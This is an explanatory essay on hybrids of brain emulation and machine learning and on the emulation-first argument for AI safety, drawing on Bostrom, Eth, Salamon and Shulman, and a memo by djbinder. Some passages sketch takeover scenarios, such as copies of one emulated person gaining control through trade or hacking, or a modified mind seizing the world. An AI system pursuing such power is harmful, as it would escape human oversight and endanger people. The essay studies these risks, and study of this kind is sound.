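# Hybrids of brain emulation and machine learning, and the question of a second transition to AI

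## Emulations, AI built from scratch, and the systems in between

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the parts of one particular brain and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. It interests AI forecasters because it offers a way to build a thinking machine by copying a mind that already works, without having to design one. The other main way is de novo AI, such as present-day language models, which people design or train without copying any particular brain.

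Some writers make the emulation-first argument, that the total risk from advanced machine intelligence would be lower if emulations arrived before human-level de novo AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a version of this argument but grants that de novo AI would probably supersede emulations, because the brain's architecture limits how far anyone can improve an emulation and de novo AI has no such limit. This later move from a world run by emulations to one run by de novo AI is called the second transition.

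The argument depends on emulations and AI built from scratch being distinct. A hybrid, which has some parts copied from a brain and others designed or trained, is neither. If hybrids can fill the whole range between the two, it is unclear whether there is a distinct second transition, or where in the range it would fall.

### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, divides the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

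Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another).

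A connectome cannot be run as a simulation by itself. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes it as a large matrix in which the entry A<sub>ij</sub> counts the synapses from neuron j to neuron i. The matrix lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, and electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine them. Carboncopies, a non-profit group that promotes brain emulation, uses the term functionalization for filling this gap by working out how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs and how its connections change with experience. A model that had every connection right but no rules for changing them could not form new memories. Researchers functionalize a connectome by recording from living brains, sometimes while switching chosen neurons on or off, and adjusting a model until its activity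 matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that wiring and recordings from the same individual are very rare, so in practice the missing values often come from other animals or from a fitting procedure.

Running the emulation means computing every neuron's state from moment to moment. The simplest common neuron model adds up its inputs until they cross a threshold and then fires, while more detailed models track the ion channels in each stretch of membrane. The emulation also needs a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, nobody needs to understand how the whole brain thinks. A complete inventory of its parts and correct local rules would be enough, so the builders might produce a working mind without knowing why it works.

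The roadmap relies on an assumption called scale separation, which is that below some level of detail, a summary can replace the full physics without changing what the brain does. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants put the necessary level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside cells. Emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Even with one, the best emulation will contain simplifications that somebody chose, so no perfectly pure copy is available as a reference point.

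### Emulating a brain and simulating its behaviour

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "emulation" from "simulation", which are near synonyms in everyday use. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing, at a chosen level of detail, the same internal causes that produce them in the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I its inputs. The brain's dynamics f produce the next state, and a function g turns the state into behaviour:

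x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model with its own state X, dynamics F and output function G simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its dynamics also match the brain's, so that F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so any copy would drift away from its original and fail a strict version of this test. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

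An example from Zanichelli and colleagues shows why this matters. A language model trained on a person's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory trace, or report that there is none.

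The condition F = f can also hold in one part of a system and fail in another. A trained replacement for a single brain region might send its neighbours the right signals but compute them in an entirely different way. The result would be a simulation inside an emulation, and the definition does not clearly classify the whole system as either.

Published thresholds help a little in deciding what counts as an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, defines a "minimal brain emulation". It must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, include different cell types, use at least point neurons (model cells with no internal shape), and work at the timescale on which neurons fire. The definition of "whole brain" is not quite settled, since the full report sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons and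 the web edition at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) sets a higher bar for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which also needs neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, chemical modulators and a virtual body.

A model can pass the minimal test without being accurate. Its accuracy, or fidelity, is how closely it matches the original brain, in behaviour or in internal causes, over a stated length of time. The length of time matters because a model can match the brain for an hour but diverge from it over a year of learning.

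Emulations also differ in whose brain they match. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without matching any particular person, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. They place a system that can fill a particular social role, such as a job, at a higher level. They use "partial brain emulation" for a working model of a subsystem or a small volume of brain.

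### De novo AI and neuromorphic AI

In Eth's account, programmers devise the algorithms that make de novo AI intelligent. An AI trained on human data still belongs in this category. A model trained on a person's diary is de novo AI, however much it sounds like the diarist, because nobody measured the diarist's brain.

Neuromorphic AI borrows structures or algorithms from brains without copying any individual's mind. Nick Bostrom, writing in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, imagines programmers learning a few of the brain's basic principles and building something from them, without reproducing the biology in detail. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* defines the term more strictly, requiring that most of the functionality come from the human brain. On both accounts, the builders may succeed without fully understanding what they have built, which is why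 Bostrom thinks the route undesirable. The LessWrong entry adds the danger that such a system would lack the close copy of human values that an emulation of a person would have.

Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first, as a design takes on the brain's messiness and becomes harder to align with chosen values, then rises steeply near a full copy, which already has human values. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data. Its single horizontal axis is also a weakness when applied to hybrids. An emulation missing a region and one with altered connection strengths could be equally "distant" from the original brain, but there is no obvious reason why they should be equally dangerous.

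The literature already describes borderline cases. Eth places a model of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. Bostrom expects that a cruder process would yield "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone achieves a good emulation. He also expects that research towards emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI even earlier. An online discussion, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, started from the hypothesis that systems close to being emulations would quickly choose to turn into something else.

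### Ways of mixing

In the least integrated hybrid, an unmodified emulation has tool models, which are separate AI systems that it consults or directs as a person uses software. Eth discusses a closer integration, in which AI connects directly to a nervous system and carries out the person's wishes. Eth expects this connection to be much easier to make with a virtual brain than with a living one.

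A second kind of hybrid keeps the copied wiring and trains the parameters attached to it. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) describes a widely used model of the fruit fly's visual system in which the connectome fixes the connections among 45,669 cells, and training on a motion-detection task sets 734 parameters. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) treats these parameters as stand-ins for physiology that nobody has measured. The model comes in fifty versions with the same wiring but different trained values.

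Training can go much further. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, kept the connection pattern of a male fly's central nervous system and trained a separate strength for each of its 25.6 million connections from scratch. The network learned to add whole numbers with sums up to 100, and got about 93% of unseen problems right. Networks with shuffled connections, in which each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs, averaged 68%. The fly's wiring therefore helped, but the network kept none of the fly's connection strengths and learned a skill that no fly has. "Copied wiring with trained parameters" describes both this network and the visual model.

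Builders can also replace a whole brain region with a learned module, a component whose parameters come from training rather than from measuring a brain. Eon Systems' virtual fly comes close to this. Its copied brain sends commands such as "forward" or "left", and a ready-made controller moves the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the controller does the work of about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord, none of which the model contains. The company's post, *Embodied brain emulation* (2026), calls the fly a work in progress.

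Pruning removes parts that the builders judge unnecessary, to save computation or to get rid of an unwanted behaviour. Splicing joins parts from several brains. The first worm connectome, from 1986, was a composite of different animals, so a model built on it would not be a copy of any actual worm. Builders can also splice trained models. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) took the best of the trained fly visual models and gave it one type of motion-detecting cell from the second-best, because no single model had all the motion-detecting cell types responding to the right directions.

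Engineers could distil an emulation without copying any of its parts. They would train a less compute-intensive neural network to imitate the emulation's behaviour or internal activity, and then run that network. A distilled emulation resembles the diary-trained model but has a far richer source of training data, because engineers could question an emulation without limit and record every neuron while it answered. The imitation might therefore be excellent, though in the terms above it would still be a simulation unless the training happened to reproduce the original's internal dynamics as well.

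### Seven stages from a copied person to a trained system

In one imaginary case, a laboratory scans a civil engineer's brain and runs the emulation, and her operators change it in stages over the following years. Up to stage 4, each stage adds a change to the earlier ones.

| Stage | System | Copied from the engineer | Designed or trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Faithful emulation | The whole brain, wiring and function | Only the simplifications that any emulation needs |
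| 1 | Emulation with external tools | The whole brain | Separate tool models that she consults |
| 2 | Emulation with tuned parameters | The wiring, and whatever settings the tuning leaves alone | Some connection strengths and neuron settings |
| 3 | Emulation with a trained hippocampus | Every other region | A learned module for the hippocampus, a region that new memories depend on |
| 4 | Emulation with several regions pruned or replaced | The remaining regions | Replacements for some of the missing regions |
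| 5 | Trained system with a copied core | One small part | Nearly everything |
| 6 | Trained system | Nothing | Everything |

Everyone would call stage 0 an emulation and stage 6 de novo AI. Stage 1 is almost as easy to classify while the link to the tools is slow, since an emulated engineer who runs a calculation and reads off the answer is doing what she did at her desk. Classification gets harder as the link speeds up. If a tool model responds as fast as one region of her brain responds to another, and supplies half of each thought, then the abilities belong to the pair, and calling the emulation "the mind" and the rest "software" starts to look like a mere convention.

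At stage 2 the verdict depends on the purpose of the tuning. Adjusting values until the model's activity matches recordings of her living brain is ordinary functionalization, which makes the model more like her. Adjusting the same values until she designs bridges faster changes her in some other way. To an outside observer the two are the same operation on the same values, and an operator may do some of each.

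The definitions give different results at stage 3. The hippocampus holds far less than a tenth of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so the system would still pass a 90% neuron count, but it would fail a requirement for an accurate connectome throughout. The neuron count is a crude test, because the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, holds most of the brain's neurons. A system that replaced it would fail even if the engineer's character and memories were unchanged. On the first day of stage 3, she might be hard to tell from her stage 0 self, because her old habits and much of her long-term knowledge lie outside the hippocampus. From then on, everything new that she remembers would have passed through a part that was never in her own brain.

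By stage 4, people would openly disagree about whether the system was still an emulation of her. It might do her old job well enough to fill her social role, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, but no longer count as an emulation of her as an individual. Someone studying labour markets could still call it an emulated worker, even if her family didn't recognise it.

Stage 5 fits the standard vocabulary worst. The nearest label is neuromorphic AI, but that term describes systems that copy general principles of the brain, while a stage 5 system contains a copy of part of one person's brain. That part may also do very little. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The resulting creature walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the realistic gait came from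 the training, and the study's point is that lifelike behaviour is not evidence of a lifelike brain. A developer could therefore accurately call a stage 5 system "brain-based" without telling a customer anything useful about it.

A distilled emulation doesn't fit clearly into the table. None of its parts are copied, which would put it at stage 6, but what it was trained to do makes it closer to the engineer than anything at stage 4. Whether it is de novo AI depends on whether "copying a brain" means measuring the brain's components or reproducing what they do, and most definitions were written before anyone needed to choose.

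### Where things stand in late 2026

The systems at the two ends of the table are at very different stages of development. De novo AI is already highly capable. Schons wrote in October 2025 that language models had surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks, and they have improved a great deal since. At the other end, complete connectomes exist for only a few species, including a worm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly, with about 140,000. The largest volume of human brain mapped synapse by synapse is about one cubic millimetre, out of more than a million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

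Working models of worm, fish and fly nervous systems exist and are improving quickly. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, Xu Yue's November 2026 report for a Chinese science newspaper, describes a model that links the fly's connectome to each of its 96 leg muscles. When given a command to turn, the model shows neural activity similar to a living fly's. Schons considers none of the models he surveyed fully accurate, and Mineault, reviewing the fly demonstrations of September 2026, states that nobody has uploaded a fly. Philip Shiu, head of engineering at Eon Systems, said in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

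Stage 0 does not yet exist for any animal. The fly models are nearer to stages 2 and 3, though their makers did not have a faithful copy to start from. These models combine real wiring with fitted parameters, and use engineered parts where the biology is missing.

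## The case for two separate transitions

The emulation-first argument starts from the premise that somebody will eventually build de novo AI far more capable than people. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the aims its builders intend. An emulation of a decent person would begin with that person's aims. It would also begin with only that person's abilities, so there would probably be time to correct a mistake. Emulations could then run in many copies, faster than their originals, and take over the work of designing safe AI. If all this is right, humanity would do better to make the smaller transition to emulations first and have them prepare for the larger one to de novo AI.

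Nick Bostrom examines this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether anyone should promote emulation research as a less risky alternative to AI. He doubts most of the argument's premises, and Eth's defence of it is partly a reply to him.

### What emulations are supposed to offer

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, lists three supposed benefits of emulations: people would understand the emulations' performance better, the emulations would inherit human values, and the takeoff would be slower. The takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

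The claim about performance rests on people's long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. Bostrom finds it plausible for an unmodified emulation. But knowing what a mind can do today is different from knowing how it will respond to enhancements, and he thinks competent programmers might design an AI that stays predictable through them. This comparison is too favorable to de novo AI as it has turned out, because developers train today's language models rather than writing out their reasoning by hand. Bostrom's doubt still matters for hybrids, which are all modified minds, because people's long experience is with unmodified ones.

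The main attraction of brain emulations is that they might inherit human motives, but Bostrom thinks this is far from guaranteed. An emulation may have to be very accurate to capture a person's values, and the reading-group guide adds that this might take more accuracy than economically useful work does. A company could then have an emulated engineer who designed good bridges before it had one who shared the original's values. It would have little commercial reason to make the emulation more accurate.

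It is uncertain how much safety even a perfect copy of a person would provide. People can be selfish and cruel, and it is hard to predict how even a well-chosen person would behave after waking up inside a computer with superhuman abilities and a chance to rule the world. Bostrom grants that an emulation is more likely to have human-like motives than a de novo AI, which might value only paperclips. He leaves readers to decide, based on their view of human nature, whether that is reassuring.

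Bostrom offers two possible reasons to expect a slower takeoff with emulations, though he treats neither as firm. Emulations use computing power inefficiently, so less spare hardware would be available when they arrived. And an AI might absorb all the available computing power into one giant mind, while emulations would surpass people only in speed and numbers. A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control, but it would also give rival groups time to catch up, and he very much doubts that a world of several competing powers would be desirable. The guide's notes suggest that progress in emulation might instead be unusually abrupt.

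Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it happens sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If so, this advantage has been shrinking as chips improve. They also think the risk depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but much more destabilising if that time is easy to steal, presumably because a thief could then run a large workforce or an army on other people's machines.

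### Why de novo AI would still follow

Even if emulations arrive first and all goes well, de novo AI would still be possible, and Bostrom, like Eth, expects its mature form to be the more powerful technology. Mature AI would make emulations obsolete for everything except preserving individual people, but emulations would not make AI obsolete. A world that develops emulations first therefore faces two dangerous transitions, while one that develops AI first may face only one.

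In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman argue that a world of emulations would not last. Their simplest reason is that if human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can do it faster. They also expect people to improve the emulations themselves by trial and error, varying the brain or its education and copying whichever version works best. A clan of copies of one person might gain control through trade or hacking and then invent powerful AI. Competition could also weaken human values once employers can engineer job skills separately from the traits that normally accompany them.

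Several of these ways out of the emulation world do not involve a separate AI project. Varying a brain until it works better, or engineering a skill apart from the rest of the mind, produces hybrids. Salamon, who gave the talk, warned that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast". So the argument that emulations are unstable supports some kind of later transition, but it gives less support to the idea that a world of faithful emulations will one day create something entirely different.

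### Emulations as the builders of AI

Salamon and Shulman nevertheless think that developing emulation first probably improves the odds of a good outcome. They treat the present as unstable too, with only a few possible lasting outcomes: extinction, totalitarianism, and an explosive growth of machine intelligence, whether controlled or uncontrolled. The choice is then between two unstable starting points for building AI, and an emulation world has some advantages.

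One argument for two separate transitions is that emulations could have more time to prepare for the second. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in developing the nuclear bomb. If the leader in emulation had a similar head start and could run its emulations a thousand times faster than people, they would experience four thousand years to design safety measures. In Bostrom's more extreme example, a six-month lead and a speed-up of 100,000 times yield fifty thousand years of thought. If the leader used those six months to secure a position that no rival could challenge, its emulations could then take as long as they liked.

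Fast emulations would also find computers slow. An hour-long experiment would seem to last about six weeks to a mind running a thousand times faster than normal. Better chips would speed up the emulations too, so the AI programs they studied would not get faster relative to them. The emulations' managers could repeatedly restart a colleague from the same saved state, test its behaviour under many conditions, and assign roles accordingly. Salamon admitted that moral objections might prevent this.

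Bostrom adds that the gap in ability between an AI and its overseers would be narrower if the overseers were numerous, fast emulations. He gives this point little weight because the gap could still be wide, but it would matter more if the emulations were also cleverer than most people.

Eth is more confident, and compares all three routes. De novo AI requires someone to specify values such as fairness or happiness in a form a machine can use, and Eth thinks even a large effort to do this might fail. Neuromorphic AI has the same problem, which emulation avoids. Because neuromorphic AI is also at the low point of Eth's J-shaped safety curve, Eth supports speeding up emulation only where this does not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

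Eth also argues that mistakes with emulations should be easier to survive. Brains tolerate small disturbances, and psychiatry can screen for antisocial tendencies. The world already contains billions of beings with human-level intelligence, and none has taken it over. An emulation might try to improve itself, but the brain's tangled structure would slow it enough for people to intervene.

Because of this, Eth expects most of the danger in an emulation-first world to come from the later shift to de novo AI, and judges emulations mainly by how well they would handle it. Emulations could quickly produce far more of the feedback from which an AI might learn human values. It is less clear whether they would be careful. People might choose especially ethical volunteers for the first scans. But Eth also draws on *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a world where emulations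 do nearly all the work and the market selects the most profitable ones. Hanson expects these emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to error than people today. The same market could also push firms to neglect safety in a race to build AI.

### Adding the two risks

Let r<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and r<sub>2</sub> the probability that the later arrival of de novo AI does so, given that the world came through the first step. The total risk of the emulation-first path is

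R = r<sub>1</sub> + (1 − r<sub>1</sub>) × r<sub>2</sub>.

The factor (1 − r<sub>1</sub>) appears because only a world that survives the emulations goes on to face AI. If r<sub>A</sub> is the risk when AI comes first, then emulation-first is the safer path only when

r<sub>2</sub> < (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>1</sub>).

Take some purely illustrative numbers. If AI first carries a 30% risk and the emulation step a 10% risk, r<sub>2</sub> must be below 0.20 / 0.90, or about 22%. The emulations would have to cut the danger of AI by roughly a quarter to make up for the danger that they brought themselves. The required cut depends heavily on how dangerous AI is to begin with:

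| Risk if AI comes first | Risk of the emulation step | r<sub>2</sub> must be below | Required cut in the AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | about 6% | about 63% |
| 30% | 10% | about 22% | about 26% |
| 80% | 10% | about 78% | about 3% |

Someone who thinks AI will very probably end in disaster would prefer to develop emulations first even if they made the AI transition only slightly safer. Someone who puts the risk at 15% would need emulations to remove most of it, and if the AI risk is no higher than the emulation risk, no reduction is enough. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion without numbers. He thinks emulations would probably make the AI transition safer but finds the effect on total risk very unclear, and says the emulation-first path should attract only those who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI.

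Pessimism alone does not justify promoting emulation research. Bostrom adds that supporters should also not be too worried about a second transition, a world of several competing powers, or the research spilling over into neuromorphic AI. They should expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default, since otherwise promoting emulation is unlikely to change which comes first. They should also want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive neither very early nor very late.

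The formula also assumes that de novo AI eventually arrives, though Salamon and Shulman mention the alternative of a lasting end to AI research. If p is the probability that somebody builds de novo AI in a world of emulations, the second term becomes (1 − r<sub>1</sub>) × p × r<sub>2</sub>. With the 30% and 10% figures, emulations that made AI no safer would still be the safer route if they had more than about a 26% chance of permanently preventing it. Much of the argument's appeal may come from the hope that emulations could refuse to build de novo AI.

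### What the argument assumes

Splitting the risk into r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> assumes that emulations are a recognisable class, that they keep human motives, and that the step from them to de novo AI is a separate event which people can prepare for or forbid. Hybrids cast doubt on each of these assumptions.

Treating emulations as a recognisable class requires a boundary between them and neuromorphic AI. In an endnote, Bostrom suggests that the boundary might depend on whether the system reproduces the values, or the whole range of mental and evaluative tendencies, of a particular person or of a generic human being. This criterion is based on what matters for safety, but it makes the claim that emulations have human motives true by definition. All the uncertainty is then about whether a given system is an emulation. To settle that, an inspector would have to find out what the system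 valued, which is the problem that copying a person was supposed to avoid. Counting neurons or comparing wiring diagrams would not be enough.

The case that emulations would keep human motives is strongest for an unmodified emulation, but the argument gives emulations work that invites modification. They are supposed to think faster than any person, perhaps become more intelligent, and oversee machines that may surpass them. Eth acknowledges that each modification risks some drift in values, but replies that emulations would not want to turn into agents they did not want to be. This is reasonable to expect, but it helps only if emulations can foresee what a change will do, and Bostrom thinks knowledge of human minds stops being a reliable guide at that point. Eth's reply also assumes that emulations would decide how they are modified, but in the market Hanson describes, their employers might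 decide.

The remaining assumption is that the second transition is a separate event. The extra centuries of thought help only if they come before powerful AI exists, and a ban must cover something that lawyers can define and inspectors can detect. However, the emulated civil engineer's operators could turn her from an emulation that uses external tools into a trained system with a small copied core without ever starting anything called an AI project. If de novo AI arrives this way, it is hard to say when the preparation should be finished or what a ban should prohibit.

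### The objection from timing

The case for two transitions assumes that emulations can come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by djbinder, a trained physicist who has worked as a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that they almost certainly will not. djbinder expects general AI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. For emulation, the memo relies on Schons's estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though Schons allows that it could take another 20 to 50 years. Even then, the emulation might be of a generic brain and unable to learn. The present gap between language models and fly brain models also suggests that AI will come first.

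Advanced AI would speed up emulation research, but djbinder thinks the physical work would still take about a year or more. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study how neurons change with experience. Researchers would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse to check that they were collecting the right information, because they could not go back to a scanned brain for a missing measurement. They would scan a person only after that. These steps mostly have to happen in sequence. They might take six months if everything worked on the first attempt, but they would more likely take over twelve.

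Running an emulation would also be expensive. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to hold in memory the state of each one and the information that governs how it changes. The memo puts the total at several petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Its unit of computing power is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that holds 80 gigabytes. One emulation running at human speed would therefore need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, which at about $2 per chip per hour would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. djbinder calls the estimates rough and left most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations, to Anthropic's AI model Claude. But even the lower figure is 100 times the cost of a human expert at $200 an hour, so the estimates could be well off without making an emulation cheaper.

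Only the memo's $80,000 case keeps every synapse. The cheaper cases assume that engineers delete the weakest synapses, perhaps half to nine-tenths of them, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still behaves correctly after such pruning. The first people to run an emulation would therefore have a strong financial reason to start altering it at once.

These estimates also weaken the lead-time argument. To follow the neurons accurately, the simulation has to advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At ten times, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculations. The memo therefore sets the limit at around five times human speed, where Bostrom's six-month lead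 yields two and a half years of thought instead of fifty thousand. Faster connections between chips or simpler neuron models might raise the limit, but at a hundred times human speed each step would last only as long as it takes to send one message between chips. Running more emulations would not make up for the lack of speed, since 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run only about fifty.

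djbinder also questions whether an emulation would deserve more trust than an AI, given that researchers can see further into language models and will have tested them much more. Antidepressants and sedatives change mood and memory through small chemical effects, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might turn out "effectively drunk or insane". This is a direct challenge to Eth's view that brains tolerate small errors. The two can be partly reconciled, because the memo accepts that people often go on thinking and speaking after losing a lot of brain tissue. It locates the fragility in the rules by which the brain changes over hours and days, so an emulation might pass every test in its first hour and go wrong later.

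If the memo is right about the order, AI would arrive, with whatever risk it carries, before anyone ran a human emulation, so there would be no earlier transition to emulations. Trained components would be available from the emulation's first day. Its operators would be paying tens of thousands of dollars an hour for thinking that a language model could often supply for a few cents, so they would probably hand over whatever work they could to trained components. djbinder does not discuss where to draw the line between emulations and hybrids, and doubts that even distilled emulations could compete with purpose-built AI. But the memo's timetable implies that the stage of pure emulation that the argument depends on may never exist.

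### Whether a halt could restore the order

A long halt to AI development could in principle let emulations catch up. djbinder treats this as the best, though unlikely, case for investing in them. In the memo, djbinder estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt, for a combined chance of 1%. Money spent now would barely change the outcome, since djbinder estimates that $100 million would bring emulations forward by about a week.

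The memo models a halt as having the same chance of collapse every month. The probability that the halt lasts long enough to build an emulation is then e<sup>−T/L</sup>, where T is the time needed to build it and L is the halt's average length. If both are one year, that probability is only 37%. For an 80% chance, L has to be about four and a half times T, so a one-year project would need a halt that lasts about four and a half years on average, and a twenty-year project about ninety.

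How long the halt would have to last depends on when it begins. The one-year timetable assumes that superintelligent AI does the research, so that only the laboratory work takes time. If the halt began before such AI existed, emulation would take closer to the decades now expected. A later halt could be short enough to be believable, but the world would already have built the kind of system that emulations were meant to help it build safely. Salamon and Shulman suggest an intermediate possibility, in which a partly controlled AI produces emulations, which then develop more sophisticated AI. That would keep some of the benefit, provided that the early AI was capable enough to do the work and safe enough to trust with people's minds.

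In either case, a halt on new AI would probably leave existing models in use. Emulations might arrive before superintelligence but would still come after language models and many other trained systems. To create the period of pure emulation described in the argument, the rules would also have to keep those existing systems out of the emulations, including any learned modules the builders had used to fill gaps in the biology.

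## Machine learning inside the emulation from the start

Builders may need learned modules to get an emulation working. If so, no halt could produce a period of pure emulations, because the line between emulation and de novo AI would blur before anyone finished an emulation. The forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives the fullest statement of this view. It says that a true human emulation would greatly help humanity, but objects to what researchers would have to make on the way to it.

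### The gap-filling argument

A brain's activity is much harder to measure than its wiring, because researchers can trace wiring in dead tissue but must record activity from living cells. Schons puts the best single-cell recordings at about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in a worm, 2% in a mouse, 1% in a fruit fly and practically none in a human. In his essay for Asimov Press, he estimates that following every neuron in a human brain would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best optical recordings achieve about 20 million. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical and ethical limits to permanently prevent recordings of this kind in humans.

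The missing measurements leave a great many values to set. By Schons's figures, even a simple model neuron has at least 100, so a human brain's 86 billion neurons would have at least 8.6 trillion. The largest attempt so far relied heavily on guesswork. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells or the connections between them. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model simulated five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed.

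People who still expect emulation to succeed propose combining coarse recordings with observations of behaviour, then training the whole model until it functions properly. They argue that with enough of this data, training will give the unmeasured parts the right values.

The essay's author replies that training finds parts that work, which is easier than finding parts that work as a human's do, because many different settings can produce the same activity. Builders can also score usefulness more easily than human-likeness or goodness, so they will tend to train for usefulness. Training a model to imitate people only partly helps. Language models imitate people fairly well but lack the human mechanisms that would make them respond as people do in unfamiliar situations. Each gap that builders fill by training therefore adds something non-human and weakens the original reason for trusting an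 emulation, which was that everything important in it came from a person.

The author imagines a model that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because it learns by trained algorithms that match the learning ability of human neurons but work differently. If the emulated civil engineer were built like this, she could answer every question in a short interview as the original would. Differences would show only as she learned, and would grow the more she did, until her operators had what the author calls "a gradually more alien general intelligence".

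The argument implies that filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning adds risk, but it doesn't establish how much. A trained value for how quickly a neuron recovers after firing and a trained substitute for the formation of long-term goals both fill gaps, but the second is surely much more dangerous. Anyone using the argument to judge a particular project would need to know which gaps its builders had filled and what training target they had used.

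### Partial emulations as a source of AI capability

The essay's second claim is about what other people could do with unfinished work. Its author uses "partial brain emulation" for anything on a computer that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful. A very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and the author often uses the term for the tools for making such models too.

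The author argues that partial emulations have to come first because brain components differ so much in size, speed, rarity and complexity that no project will master them all at once. To skip that stage, a project would have to collect no usable brain data for 95% of its life and then suddenly get all of it. The author thinks that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a project that makes much progress will most likely end up in that range.

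The harm comes from AI developers, who don't need the parts that make a mind human. A company could take a model of mouse cortex, the outer layer of the brain, make it many times larger and train it for whatever work the company wanted done. The author cites Flourish, which reportedly has $500 million in funding. One neuroscientist there has spoken of collecting data to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

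This account fits Bostrom's earlier warning in The Conversation that emulation work would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a distorted human-like mind. He also wrote there that emulation needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. The gap-filling argument suggests how both could be true, because engineers who lack a theory of a copied circuit can still train it until it does something useful.

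The essay's author considers several ways to prevent the spillover and rejects them all:

- A single secret project could do all the research before releasing anything, but it would have to avoid leaks for many years.
- A project could copy a brain without extracting any principles from it, and shut down if the copy failed. But a method that can copy a whole brain could probably copy a piece of cortex some time earlier.
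- Builders could reproduce only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out the slow changes behind learning. The result might be accurate for 30 seconds, but it could not form new concepts or long-term memories. The author guesses that a "one-minute-human" would be about as useful as a language model, and those already exist.

One commenter on the essay objects that AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brains, so a leak would hardly matter. The commenter also doubts that copying neurons would reveal how intelligence works. Researchers can already read every activation inside a language model, but this has not given them a theory of its intelligence.

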